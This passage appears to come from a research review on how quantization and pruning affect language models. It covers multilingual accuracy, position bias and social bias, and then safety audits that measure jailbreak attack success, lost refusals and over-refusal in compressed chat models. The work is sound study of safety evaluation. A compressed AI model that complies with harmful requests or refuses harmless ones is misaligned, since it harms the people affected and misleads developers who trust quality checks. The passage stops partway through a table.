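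Their paired test puts the same question to the model in two formats. In the open format, the model writes an answer, always taking the most likely next token. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones. They kept only questions that the original model got right in both formats, and counted how many the pruned model could still recognise but no longer produce. The share was 12% in English and much higher in other languages:

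| Language | Recognised but not produced | Accuracy lost to pruning, no example in the prompt | Accuracy lost, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |

The last two columns come from a run with shorter passages, so the Swahili loss differs slightly from the 21.3 points above.

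When the pruned model recognised the right answer but did not produce it, the answer's first token still ranked high, with a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Pruning therefore mostly replaced the right answer with a close competitor, as expected under the noise account for decisions with small margins. If the pruned model had been giving a stock reply, the right answer would have dropped in rank on every question.

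Some answers scored as failures were nearly right. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The scoring checks for the reference wording, so it counts the second answer as a failure. Two other measures of overlap with the reference gave results in the same direction, but they would also penalise a vaguer answer.

The pruned model often still produced the right answer under random sampling. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the single most likely answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A user would still have to know which of the ten to believe. Sampling produced a right answer for 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so pruning may have done more damage in those two languages.

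Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often demotes an answer instead of erasing it. Because the passage was in the prompt, their test measures reading a text and wording an answer more than remembering facts. They acknowledge that the single example may have helped by showing the expected format. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini showed this demotion even more often than Qwen3-8B, whereas the smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to recognise the answer.

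### Whether small languages lose more

The Swahili result suggests that compression hurts performance more in languages the model saw little of in training. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a model with 103 billion parameters. With a coarse 4-bit method, the model's scores fell by an average of 0.7% in five languages with Latin script and by 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The amount of text in each language in a public web collection explained 63% of the variation in losses between the nine languages, compared with 24% at 8 bits. The model's own training data is not public, and the languages with less text in the collection mostly use non-Latin scripts, so the effect of training data is hard to separate from the effect of script.

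Human raters did not confirm the difference between scripts. They compared replies from the original model and a finer 4-bit version to 150 difficult prompts in each language. The quantized model did worst in French (−16.6%) and Japanese (−16.0%), and lost 4.6% in both Spanish and Korean. On this scale, −16% means the quantized model won 42% of the comparisons instead of 50%. Marchisio and colleagues compare the Japanese figure with a 1.7% loss on automatic tests and conclude that such tests severely underestimate the damage, but win rates and accuracy are on different scales. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 8%, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

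Marchisio and colleagues found that quantized multilingual models showed no general drift toward English, their most common training language, even where the quality of their answers declined. They tested whether models replied in the language the user wanted. When the prompt was in that language, the largest model did so 99.2% of the time before the coarse 4-bit quantization and 99.3% after it. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the rate rose from 91.5% to 92.8%. Quantizing a 35-billion-parameter model to 8 bits also raised the rate, from 66.5% to 68.9%, although some other quantized versions did slightly worse.

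Larger differences between languages appear at more extreme settings. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation between English and 55 languages. The largest models rarely lost more than one point at 4 bits. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating into French or Japanese and about 17 when translating into Bengali or Malayalam. The quality score is reliable only within one language pair, so a 17-point loss is not necessarily eight times as bad as a 2-point loss. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) reports a smaller spread for pruning. With 40% of its weights removed, BLOOMZ-7.1B lost 7.9% in Kannada, 4.8% in Arabic and 3.1% in English.

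Other comparisons found no special harm to small languages. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, tested seven compression methods and saw no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data. They do report that compression favours English over other languages in general. Half of their multilingual score, however, comes from a test of social bias. A comparison of MMLU in English with a related exam in 14 languages gives a more mixed picture for Llama-3.1-8B:

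| Compression | English accuracy kept | Accuracy kept across 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 66% | 73% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 79% | 83% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 100% | 97% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 100% | 88% |
| Half the layers removed, then distilled | 99% | 76% |

Pruning lowered this model's score at least as much on the English exam as on the multilingual one, while quantization and distillation lowered it more on the multilingual exam. The two exams contain different questions, so small differences between the columns mean little.

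Some of the harm compression does to a model's performance in a language may come from the calibration text, a sample, usually in English, that many compression methods use to decide which weights matter. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized Llama 3.3 70B with samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam. The sample's language made no significant difference to the model's answers in English or Norwegian, even in a version about a sixth of the original size. Despite the paper's title, this shows only that the sample's language hardly mattered, not that quantization did equally little harm to performance in Norwegian and English.

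The choice of calibration sample mattered more under heavier compression. In Marie and Fujita's translation experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, switching the sample from English to Bengali changed scores by at most 0.2 points at 4 bits, but helped with Bengali at 2 bits. Wen and colleagues found that a balanced sample in nine languages improved both open answers and multiple choice for Qwen3-8B, and left the gap between the two formats almost unchanged. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a sample to choose which two blocks of layers to delete from Llama-3.2-1B, and found that a balanced one helped Hindi and Marathi but sharply worsened Tamil. The choice of calibration text can therefore affect which languages suffer, as can how common each language was in training.

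### When the answer follows the position

None of these tests shows a compressed model giving the same answer regardless of the question. Khan, L and Misri (2026) looked for this in *Bits or permutations?* by asking each multiple-choice question several times with the options in different orders. They tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 questions each, after simply rounding every weight to the nearest permitted value.

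A model's skew toward a position is measured as the total variation distance between its choices and an even split. If a model answering four-option questions picks A 78% of the time and every other letter less than 25%, its skew is 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Favourite position | Skew | Accuracy after averaging four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | D (40%) | 0.15 | 54.8% |
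| | 4 | 35.1% | A (78%) | 0.53 | 47.8% |
| | 3 | 25.4% | A (87%) | 0.62 | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | A (29%) | 0.07 | 71.2% |
| | 4 | 61.8% | B (37%) | 0.12 | 66.8% |
| | 3 | 26.6% | A (72%) | 0.47 | 28.0% |

One question is which items would be most useful at home during a power failure: flashlights and extra batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, or insect spray and jackets. The original 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the flashlights in all four orders of the options. The 4-bit version chose position A every time, so it was right only when the flashlights came first.

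The content of the options still affected the 4-bit model's answers. Averaged over the four orders, it gave the flashlights a probability of 0.38 and the next option 0.24. Each option appeared in each position once, so the preference for A cancelled out. This resembles the log-odds example with fading evidence. Khan and colleagues picked the question by a rule designed to find such a case, but the table shows that the problem was common. Averaging the four orders raised the 4-bit model's accuracy by almost 13 points. At 3 bits, averaging no longer helped because the content barely affected the model's answers.

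The loss of accuracy alone does not explain the skew. Replacing enough of the original answers with random guesses to lower accuracy by the same amount would have produced a skew of about 0.06 at 4 bits in both models. Both models developed a default answer when rounding weakened them, but their original preferences did not predict which answer it would be. The smaller model switched from D to A, and the larger one from A to B.

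To test whether rounding itself was responsible, Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same average size in each group of 64 weights. In the smaller model, one set of random errors gave a skew of 0.15, no higher than the original model's, and another gave 0.37. In the larger model, the only set they tested on all the questions gave 0.19, more than rounding did, but it also lowered accuracy much further, to 50.0%. Random damage can therefore also create a preference for a position, and two sets of errors are too few to show whether rounding creates a stronger one. An ordinary before-and-after test lacks even this control and compares the original with only one damaged copy, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from chance effects in that copy.

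The set-up may also exaggerate how often a default would appear in ordinary use. Khan and colleagues read only the scores of the letters A to D, which forces a choice among them. At 3 bits, the larger model gave those four letters a combined probability of only 7.6%, so a free reply would usually have started with something else. They also used the simplest kind of rounding on two very small models, and more careful methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits.

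Compression can shift a model toward a default before it changes many answers. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. Quantization to 4 bits flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers and barely changed accuracy. But it could still shift the scores for "yes" and "no" toward the scores the model gives when the real image is replaced by an average over images. An average image carries little information about the particular question, so this is a shift toward the answer the model gives without evidence.

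### Remembered facts and text in the prompt

Compression may weaken a model's recall of facts before it weakens the model's use of its prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared pruned models with models that were smaller from the start. In both cases, reducing size by more than 30% significantly weakened the recall of facts from pretraining. The models largely kept their ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long text or working out a rule from examples, even after a reduction of 60 to 70%. A heavily pruned model should therefore make more mistakes when it answers from memory than when it has a document to consult.

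The experiment with Qwen3-8B supports this for English. With half its weights removed, the model lost only 1.1 points when it had a passage to read. In Swahili, also with a passage, it lost 21.3 points, so removing weights evidently harms the ability to use a text more in some languages than in others.

Von Rad and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about memory. They report a "knowledge bias", meaning that compressed models keep most of their factual knowledge but get much worse at multi-step reasoning. After pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its average score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

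The contrast is partly due to the form of the tests. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a model can get a quarter of the MMLU questions right by guessing. The pruned model's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Its margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, so it kept 43% of that margin, about half the figure for knowledge as a whole. Guessing gives no comparable score on mathematics problems that require a written number. Choosing a fact from a list is also easier than producing it. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, since a model can still recognise facts that it has trouble recalling.

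The calibration text, which engineers use to choose which weights to prune, also explains some of the lost reasoning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with mathematics and science questions, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of the GSM8K problems instead of 36.9%, with the same share of weights removed. It also kept its performance on the knowledge tests. The same change did not noticeably help quantized models.

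### Social bias

Compression can make a model look more biased on one test and less biased on another. Von Rad and colleagues tested compressed models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups that a model can answer by relying on a stereotype. In Llama-3.1-8B, every compression method lowered the share of correct answers. It fell from 79.2% to 76.1% with AWQ, to 56.8% with an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, and to 50.5% with Wanda. In Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ raised the share from 83.1% to 84.6%, and Wanda lowered it only to 79.4%.

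A model can score lower on this test without stereotyping more, because a wrong answer may follow the stereotype, go against it, or ignore facts stated in the question. Llama scored 37.3% after a stricter form of Wanda removed two weights from every group of four. That is close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three options, so probably many of its mistakes did not follow stereotypes. Counting the wrong answers that do would show whether the model's errors lean toward stereotypes, which the overall score cannot show.

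The separate fairness score combines tests of whether a model recognises stereotypes, disagrees with them and avoids favouring a group. The quantized, pruned and distilled versions of Llama kept between 68% and 94% of the original score. For Qwen the range was 58% to 124%, and a distilled student scored highest. The stricter form of Wanda pruning left Llama with a better fairness score than the ordinary form (94% and 85%), although it damaged the model's abilities much more. This may be because a badly damaged model no longer expresses any preference consistently. Across 17 combinations of model and method, fairness had no significant correlation with retained ability, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

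According to the summary by Khan and colleagues, Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased after quantization, even though the overall bias scores did not change. Quantizing to 4 bits changed four to six times as many responses as quantizing to 8 bits. An unchanged overall score can still hide harm to one group if the flips for that group go mostly toward bias and the flips for another go mostly away from it.

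The test format matters too. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ferrara, in which quantized Qwen and Gemma models still chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions but wrote more biased text when they answered freely. Multiple-choice tests alone would have missed this increase in bias.

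## Safety audits of compressed chat models

A safety audit compares how often a chat model and its compressed copy refuse the same harmful requests. Many audits instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The refusal rate and attack success rate don't always add up to 100%, because a reply can be gibberish, or open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway.

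Later papers cite an early audit, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), for different findings. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) cites it as evidence that quantized models are much safer than pruned ones. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites its finding that two quantization methods degraded safety, and *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. All three summaries can be right because Hong and colleagues measured several aspects of trustworthiness, but none of them shows whether compression makes models refuse more or less often.

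### Fifty-one versions of six models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether developers can skip safety tests when a compressed model still writes well. The audit covers 51 versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Most versions use llama.cpp's file format, where names such as Q8_0 and Q2_K give the approximate number of bits per weight. Six others use GPTQ and five use AWQ, all at 4 bits per weight. AWQ rescales weights before rounding to protect those that matter most to the model's activations.

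The safety tests include plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts (requests wrapped in text meant to bypass refusal), and questions about social bias and common misconceptions. The quality tests compare the replies with reference texts and measure their coherence. Kadadekar looked for builds in which quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10, because a developer who checked only quality would approve them. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit:

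| Model | Build | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

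The table leaves out four of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, all of them Qwen models. Both builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which seems to describe the same experiment, classes both builds of Qwen2.5-7B as neutral.

llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did much better. According to the judge, none of its six builds changed refusal by more than 2.73 points in either direction. The refusal figures in the table are all multiples of 1/220, so Kadadekar probably used 220 prompts per build, and 2.73 points would be a net change of six replies. The largest judged change was 8.18 points at Q3_K_S and 16.36 at Q2_K.

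AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusal rates most in the smallest models. Rates fell by 62 to 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 55 in Phi-2 (2.7 billion), 21 to 23 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. The two Llama models are the fairest comparison because they come from the same developer and generation, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### How reliable the largest losses are

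The losses of up to 68 points were probably measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, gemma3:12b, judge the replies. By that measure, the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds still changed by more than 50 points, though no GPTQ build changed by more than 51.36. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, so the judge's labels alone would not put Llama-3.2-1B in that format over the 10-point limit. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two measures of refusal differ by 65.45 points.

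Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and each of the ten builds stayed in its original category. Both judges are language models, and no person checked their labels. Sonnet was stricter about harmful content accompanied by disclaimers, which suggests that such replies are hard to label consistently.

Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the smallest safety effect the tests could reliably detect was 18.3 points. Four of the nine builds lost less than that.

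Differences in software could explain part of the larger losses. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp, AWQ and GPTQ builds in three different programs. If the programs formatted conversations differently, that alone could change refusal. The quality score of Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ, and there is no obvious reason why rounding alone would improve a model that much. Kaya ran AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B in the same program as the original and found no significant shift with AWQ and 5.2 points less compliance with GPTQ. Kadadekar's builds of that model lost more than 20 points of refusal with both methods. The two studies also used different prompts and different implementations of AWQ and GPTQ, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the software. Running the uncompressed model in all three programs would isolate that effect.

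Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. For example, one quality score rose with refusal in three models and fell with it in the other three. A developer therefore can't use any of these quality scores as a general substitute for a safety test. The result is close to what unrelated measures would produce, since about 97% of pairings would have mixed signs if the sign were random in each of the six models. It does not mean that better quality comes at the expense of safety.

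### Audits that find little change at 4 bits

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with some of the same methods. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A panel of six language models judged about 322,000 replies.

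At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Safety deteriorated most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, initially the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. If each model were equally likely to become more or less compliant, two or fewer of the nine would become more compliant about 9% of the time, so this count is only weak evidence that quantization generally makes models more cautious.

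Higher temperatures made the less safe models inconsistent. At the highest temperature, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53%, although average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and a high temperature together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. An audit that takes one random reply per request can therefore produce a fairly stable average even though many individual decisions would change if it were run again.

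Prosvirnin and colleagues compared six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming words. They identified refusals from the opening words of each reply. Two of the six models were unusual variants, and the other four gave these refusal rates:

| Model | Harmful requests, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Harmless requests, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
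| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

All four models refused slightly more harmful requests at 4 bits than at 16. The largest increase, 3.5 points, is a net change of 11 requests and could easily be chance. Grading by a separate model showed no increase in harmful replies at 4 bits in any of the six models. *Silent Alarm* describes greater compliance with dangerous prompts as the main vulnerability of quantized models. It bases this conclusion on measurements taken inside the models before they reply, but the replies do not support it.

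Both unusual variants were versions of Qwen3-4B. One had extra safety training that discouraged unnecessary refusals. It typically warned that a request was illegal, then offered an alternative. The search for refusal phrases gave it a refusal rate of 0% at every precision, while the grading model rated 34.5% of its original replies harmful. An audit that relies on stock phrases cannot detect a change in either direction for a model like this.

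In the other variant, developers had removed the tendency to refuse. Quantization to 4 bits lowered its share of harmful replies from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, just as it restores some text that models were made to forget. However, the drop was only about nine replies, and the variant still refused none of the harmful requests.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports more consistent losses of safety. Its tests include 939 instructions that a model should refuse, as well as harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. It covers static quantization, which fixes the rounding scales in advance, and dynamic quantization, which calculates them during use.

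### When the method also retrains the model

Some quantization methods train the model further so that it works better at low precision. Any change in refusal can then come from the training, the rounding or both. *Q-resafe* tested three such methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Before quantization, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. After quantization with ten harmless example conversations, it was:

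| Method | Llama 2, 8 bits | Llama 2, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

All the rates rose well above the originals, but going from 8 bits to 4 added only 0.6 to 2.3 points. If rounding had caused most of the damage, the 8-bit builds should have had much lower rates than the 4-bit ones. The further training is a more likely cause, although Chen and colleagues did not check this by training an unquantized model on the same examples. When they replaced the harmless examples with ten that encouraged compliance, attack success in the 4-bit Llama builds reached 71% to 85%.

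AWQ does not train the model, so Chen and colleagues tested it with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal. The 4-bit Llama build then had an attack success rate of 42.4%. Comparing this with 0.3% would attribute the effect of the sampling settings to quantization. A better baseline is the starting rate of 29.8% that they also report, apparently for the original model under similar settings, which would make the increase 12.6 points. For Gemma, the corresponding increase is from 9.4% to 17.9%.

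In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, including their own set of 1,067 questions. Four of the quantization methods they tested round a finished model, and two also involve training. Both kinds could weaken safety, and no method was consistently best across models, precisions and benchmarks. Some methods designed for a particular precision, such as 2 or 4 bits, did best at that precision.

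Kharinaev and colleagues found that methods involving training, such as QLoRA, were less safe, but Chen and colleagues conclude that they usually preserve safety better than rounding a finished model, provided the training examples are harmless. The comparison in *Q-resafe* includes AWQ's result from the harder test, which makes rounding alone look worse. Kharinaev and colleagues had people label 4,268 answers, enough for four full sets of replies to their questions, whereas most other audits rely on language models or phrase searches.

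### Rounding a model's working memory

Serving software can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only about 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by model family, and no precision was safe for all of them.

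*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for individual models on 520 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B remained safe, Mistral-7B lost some of its refusals, and Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its protection. Gemma-2-9B's safety collapsed at 2 bits. Random sampling changed the flip rates by less than 5 points, so the collapse did not depend on always choosing the most likely token.

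Qwen2.5-7B was among the least affected models when Kadadekar quantized its weights to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ. A model that keeps its refusals under weight quantization can therefore still lose them under cache quantization.

### Pruned chat models

Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, and gave Wanda either ordinary instructions or harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused as its calibration text. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack:

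| Model | Plain requests, no chat format | Chat format, varied sampling | With adversarial text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 16% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 17% | 2.2% | 24% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refused requests | 17% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | 60% | 1% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | 1% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 4% | 11.2% | 13% |
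| Llama 3, Wanda with refused requests | 1% | 7% | 4% |

In a test that left out the markers Llama 2 normally uses to identify where a user's message begins and ends, magnitude pruning raised attack success on plain requests from 16% to 60%, while Wanda changed it by one percentage point. With the markers in place, the magnitude-pruned model refused almost everything, even under sampling settings that can weaken refusal. Pruning seems to have made its refusals depend much more on the chat format. People who use the model through ordinary chat software, which adds the markers automatically, might not notice that its refusals have weakened without them.

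Counting every reply without a refusal phrase can also exaggerate the danger, because an irrelevant answer then counts as a successful attack. The magnitude-pruned Llama 2 was generally less capable, answering 69% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, compared with 79% for the Wanda version made with ordinary instructions. Llama 3 lost so much ability under magnitude pruning that Chhabra and Khalili left it out.

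Wanda did more harm when the requests included adversarial text. Using refused requests as the sample limited this damage in both models, probably because Wanda then scored the weights involved in refusal as important. The study proposes a reason why quantized models should be safer than pruned ones, but it does not report attack success for its own quantized models. It bases that ranking on Hong and colleagues and other earlier work.

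Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that light pruning raised refusal. Removing a small share of the weights and removing half may therefore push refusal in opposite directions.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Fewer audits measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Kadadekar's classification includes an over-refusal category, but it covers builds that lose quality and refuse more often on harmful-request tests, so it does not show whether they also refuse harmless requests. *Q-resafe* measures general usefulness but does not report how often the models refuse harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili used harmless requests to study the mechanism of refusal but did not compare how often the original and compressed models refused them.

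*Silent Alarm* found little change in how often models refused harmless prompts. At 4 bits, over-refusal in the four ordinary models changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. The three Qwen models refused slightly more harmful requests and slightly fewer harmless ones, but the differences are too small to tell whether this is a real improvement.

Kaya found larger and less uniform shifts in three models quantized to 4 bits:

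| Model | Plain harmless requests refused, original | Change at 4 bits (points) | Harmless requests in jailbreak style refused, original | Change at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | −6.4 | 8.6% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% | −0.4 | 9.5% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | +1.2 | 21.0% | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama also complied with fewer harmful jailbreak prompts, so it had become less likely to answer prompts written in that style, whether or not the request was harmful. A test with only plain harmless questions would have missed this.

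### Direction by method, precision and size

The next table brings the audits together. An empty cell means that there is no before-and-after result for harmless requests.

| Compression | Precision or sparsity | Models | Response to harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp formats | 4 to 8 bits | 1B to 7B | Refusal changes by less than 3 points | | Kadadekar |
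| llama.cpp formats | 2 to 3 bits | 1B to 7B | Refusal falls by 11 to 14 points in at least 3 of 12 builds | | Kadadekar |
| AWQ and GPTQ | 4 bits | 1B to 3B | Refusal falls by 21 to 68 points in 5 of 7 builds | | Kadadekar |
| AWQ and GPTQ | 4 bits | 7B | Refusal falls by 12 to 16 points in Mistral, neutral in Qwen | | Kadadekar |
| AWQ | 4 bits | Nine models | Attack success steady or lower in seven, doubles in SmolLM3-3B | | Prasad and Pal |
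| NF4 | 4 bits | 1.7B to 9B | Refusal rises by 0.4 to 3.5 points | Changes by 1 point or less | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Simple rounding | 4 bits | 3B to 4B | Direction depends on the model and test | Changes by −8.6 to +5.7 points | Kaya |
| Quantization with further training | 4 and 8 bits | 7B | Attack success rises by 9 to 42 points | | Chen and colleagues |
| Cache quantization | Varies by model | 3.8B to 72B | Refusal can collapse | | Xu and colleagues |
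| Wanda pruning | 50% removed | 7B to 8B | Attack success on plain requests rises by 0 to 3 points | | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Magnitude pruning | 50% removed | 7B | Attack success rises by 44 points without the chat format | | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Light pruning | Small share removed | | Refusal rises | | Hasan and colleagues |

Large losses of refusal are more common in the table than large gains, partly because the models start with high refusal rates. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 0.3% of the plain harmful requests in *Q-resafe*, so its refusal rate could rise by at most 0.3 points but fall by almost 100. As in the earlier noise example, a test with so little room for gains can show a loss even if compression has no bias toward compliance.

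The choice of models may affect an audit's result as much as the choice of prompts. A model that already answers many harmful requests probably refuses many others by a small margin, which would fit the large loss of refusals in SmolLM3-3B. Small models may be vulnerable for the same reason, but size alone doesn't predict a loss, since Qwen3-1.7B refused slightly more at 4 bits.

Several of the studies that report losses, including *Q-resafe*, also introduce a method to repair them. Their tests have to produce enough damage for a repair to make a measurable difference, so they may overstate the damage in ordinary use. This makes their averages a poor guide to the typical compressed model, though it does not make their measurements wrong.

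Methods with the same name can also produce different builds. "AWQ at 4 bits" does not specify the sample text, the number of weights that share a scale, or the software that runs the compressed model. Most audits test only one build for each combination of model and setting. Testing several AWQ builds of the same model with the same prompts and software would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between builds.

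## Experiments that look for the cause of a refusal shift

A 4-bit build differs from the original model by one particular set of rounding errors, and many other sets would change the weights by just as much. If a build refuses less often than the original, the cause may be the size of the change, in which case almost any equally large change to that model would have the same effect. If the cause is the pattern of the errors, another 4-bit build of the same model could refuse more often.

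Audits could disagree under either explanation, because they test different models as well as different builds. Comparing an original with a single build can't show which explanation is correct. An experimenter can also add artificial errors of the same size as the real ones, called matched perturbations, and check whether refusal shifts in the same way. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for general task performance in 2024. According to Kaya's summary, real and artificial errors had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others. Kaya then ran the comparison for refusal.

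### Measuring a shift in refusal

Kaya tested three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in two settings. In the "forced start", the model receives one of 562 harmful requests, and its reply already begins with eight tokens of a compliant answer taken from a copy of the same model with its refusals disabled. This setting tests whether a model that has begun to comply will continue. In the "free start", the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the reply from the beginning.

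Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data. The plan is public, but the dated history showing when each part was written is available only on request. Every comparison is paired, with both builds answering the same prompts. The statistical test uses only the prompts whose label changed, to determine whether they split between the two directions more unevenly than expected by chance if both directions were equally likely.

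An 8-bit build of each model served as a control, because 8-bit quantization hardly affects how well a model predicts text. Running the original weights twice gave identical replies. The 8-bit builds changed the wording of 65% to 93% of the forced-start replies and the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of them. The rate of harmful replies, however, moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A changed label on a single request is therefore weak evidence that quantization had an effect. The 4-bit builds changed 8.0% to 18.5% of the labels. Two randomly sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed about as often (18.9%) as a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build (19.4%).

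Some software gives different results when the same run is repeated, which makes such a control more important. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, restarting one serving program changed up to 22 of about 2,400 decisions. With llama.cpp, a restart changed none, while 8-bit quantization changed 21 in one model and 25 in another.

### Two shifts with opposite signs

The table shows how much the share of harmful or compliant replies changed at 4 bits, in percentage points, according to Kaya's judge model:

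| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
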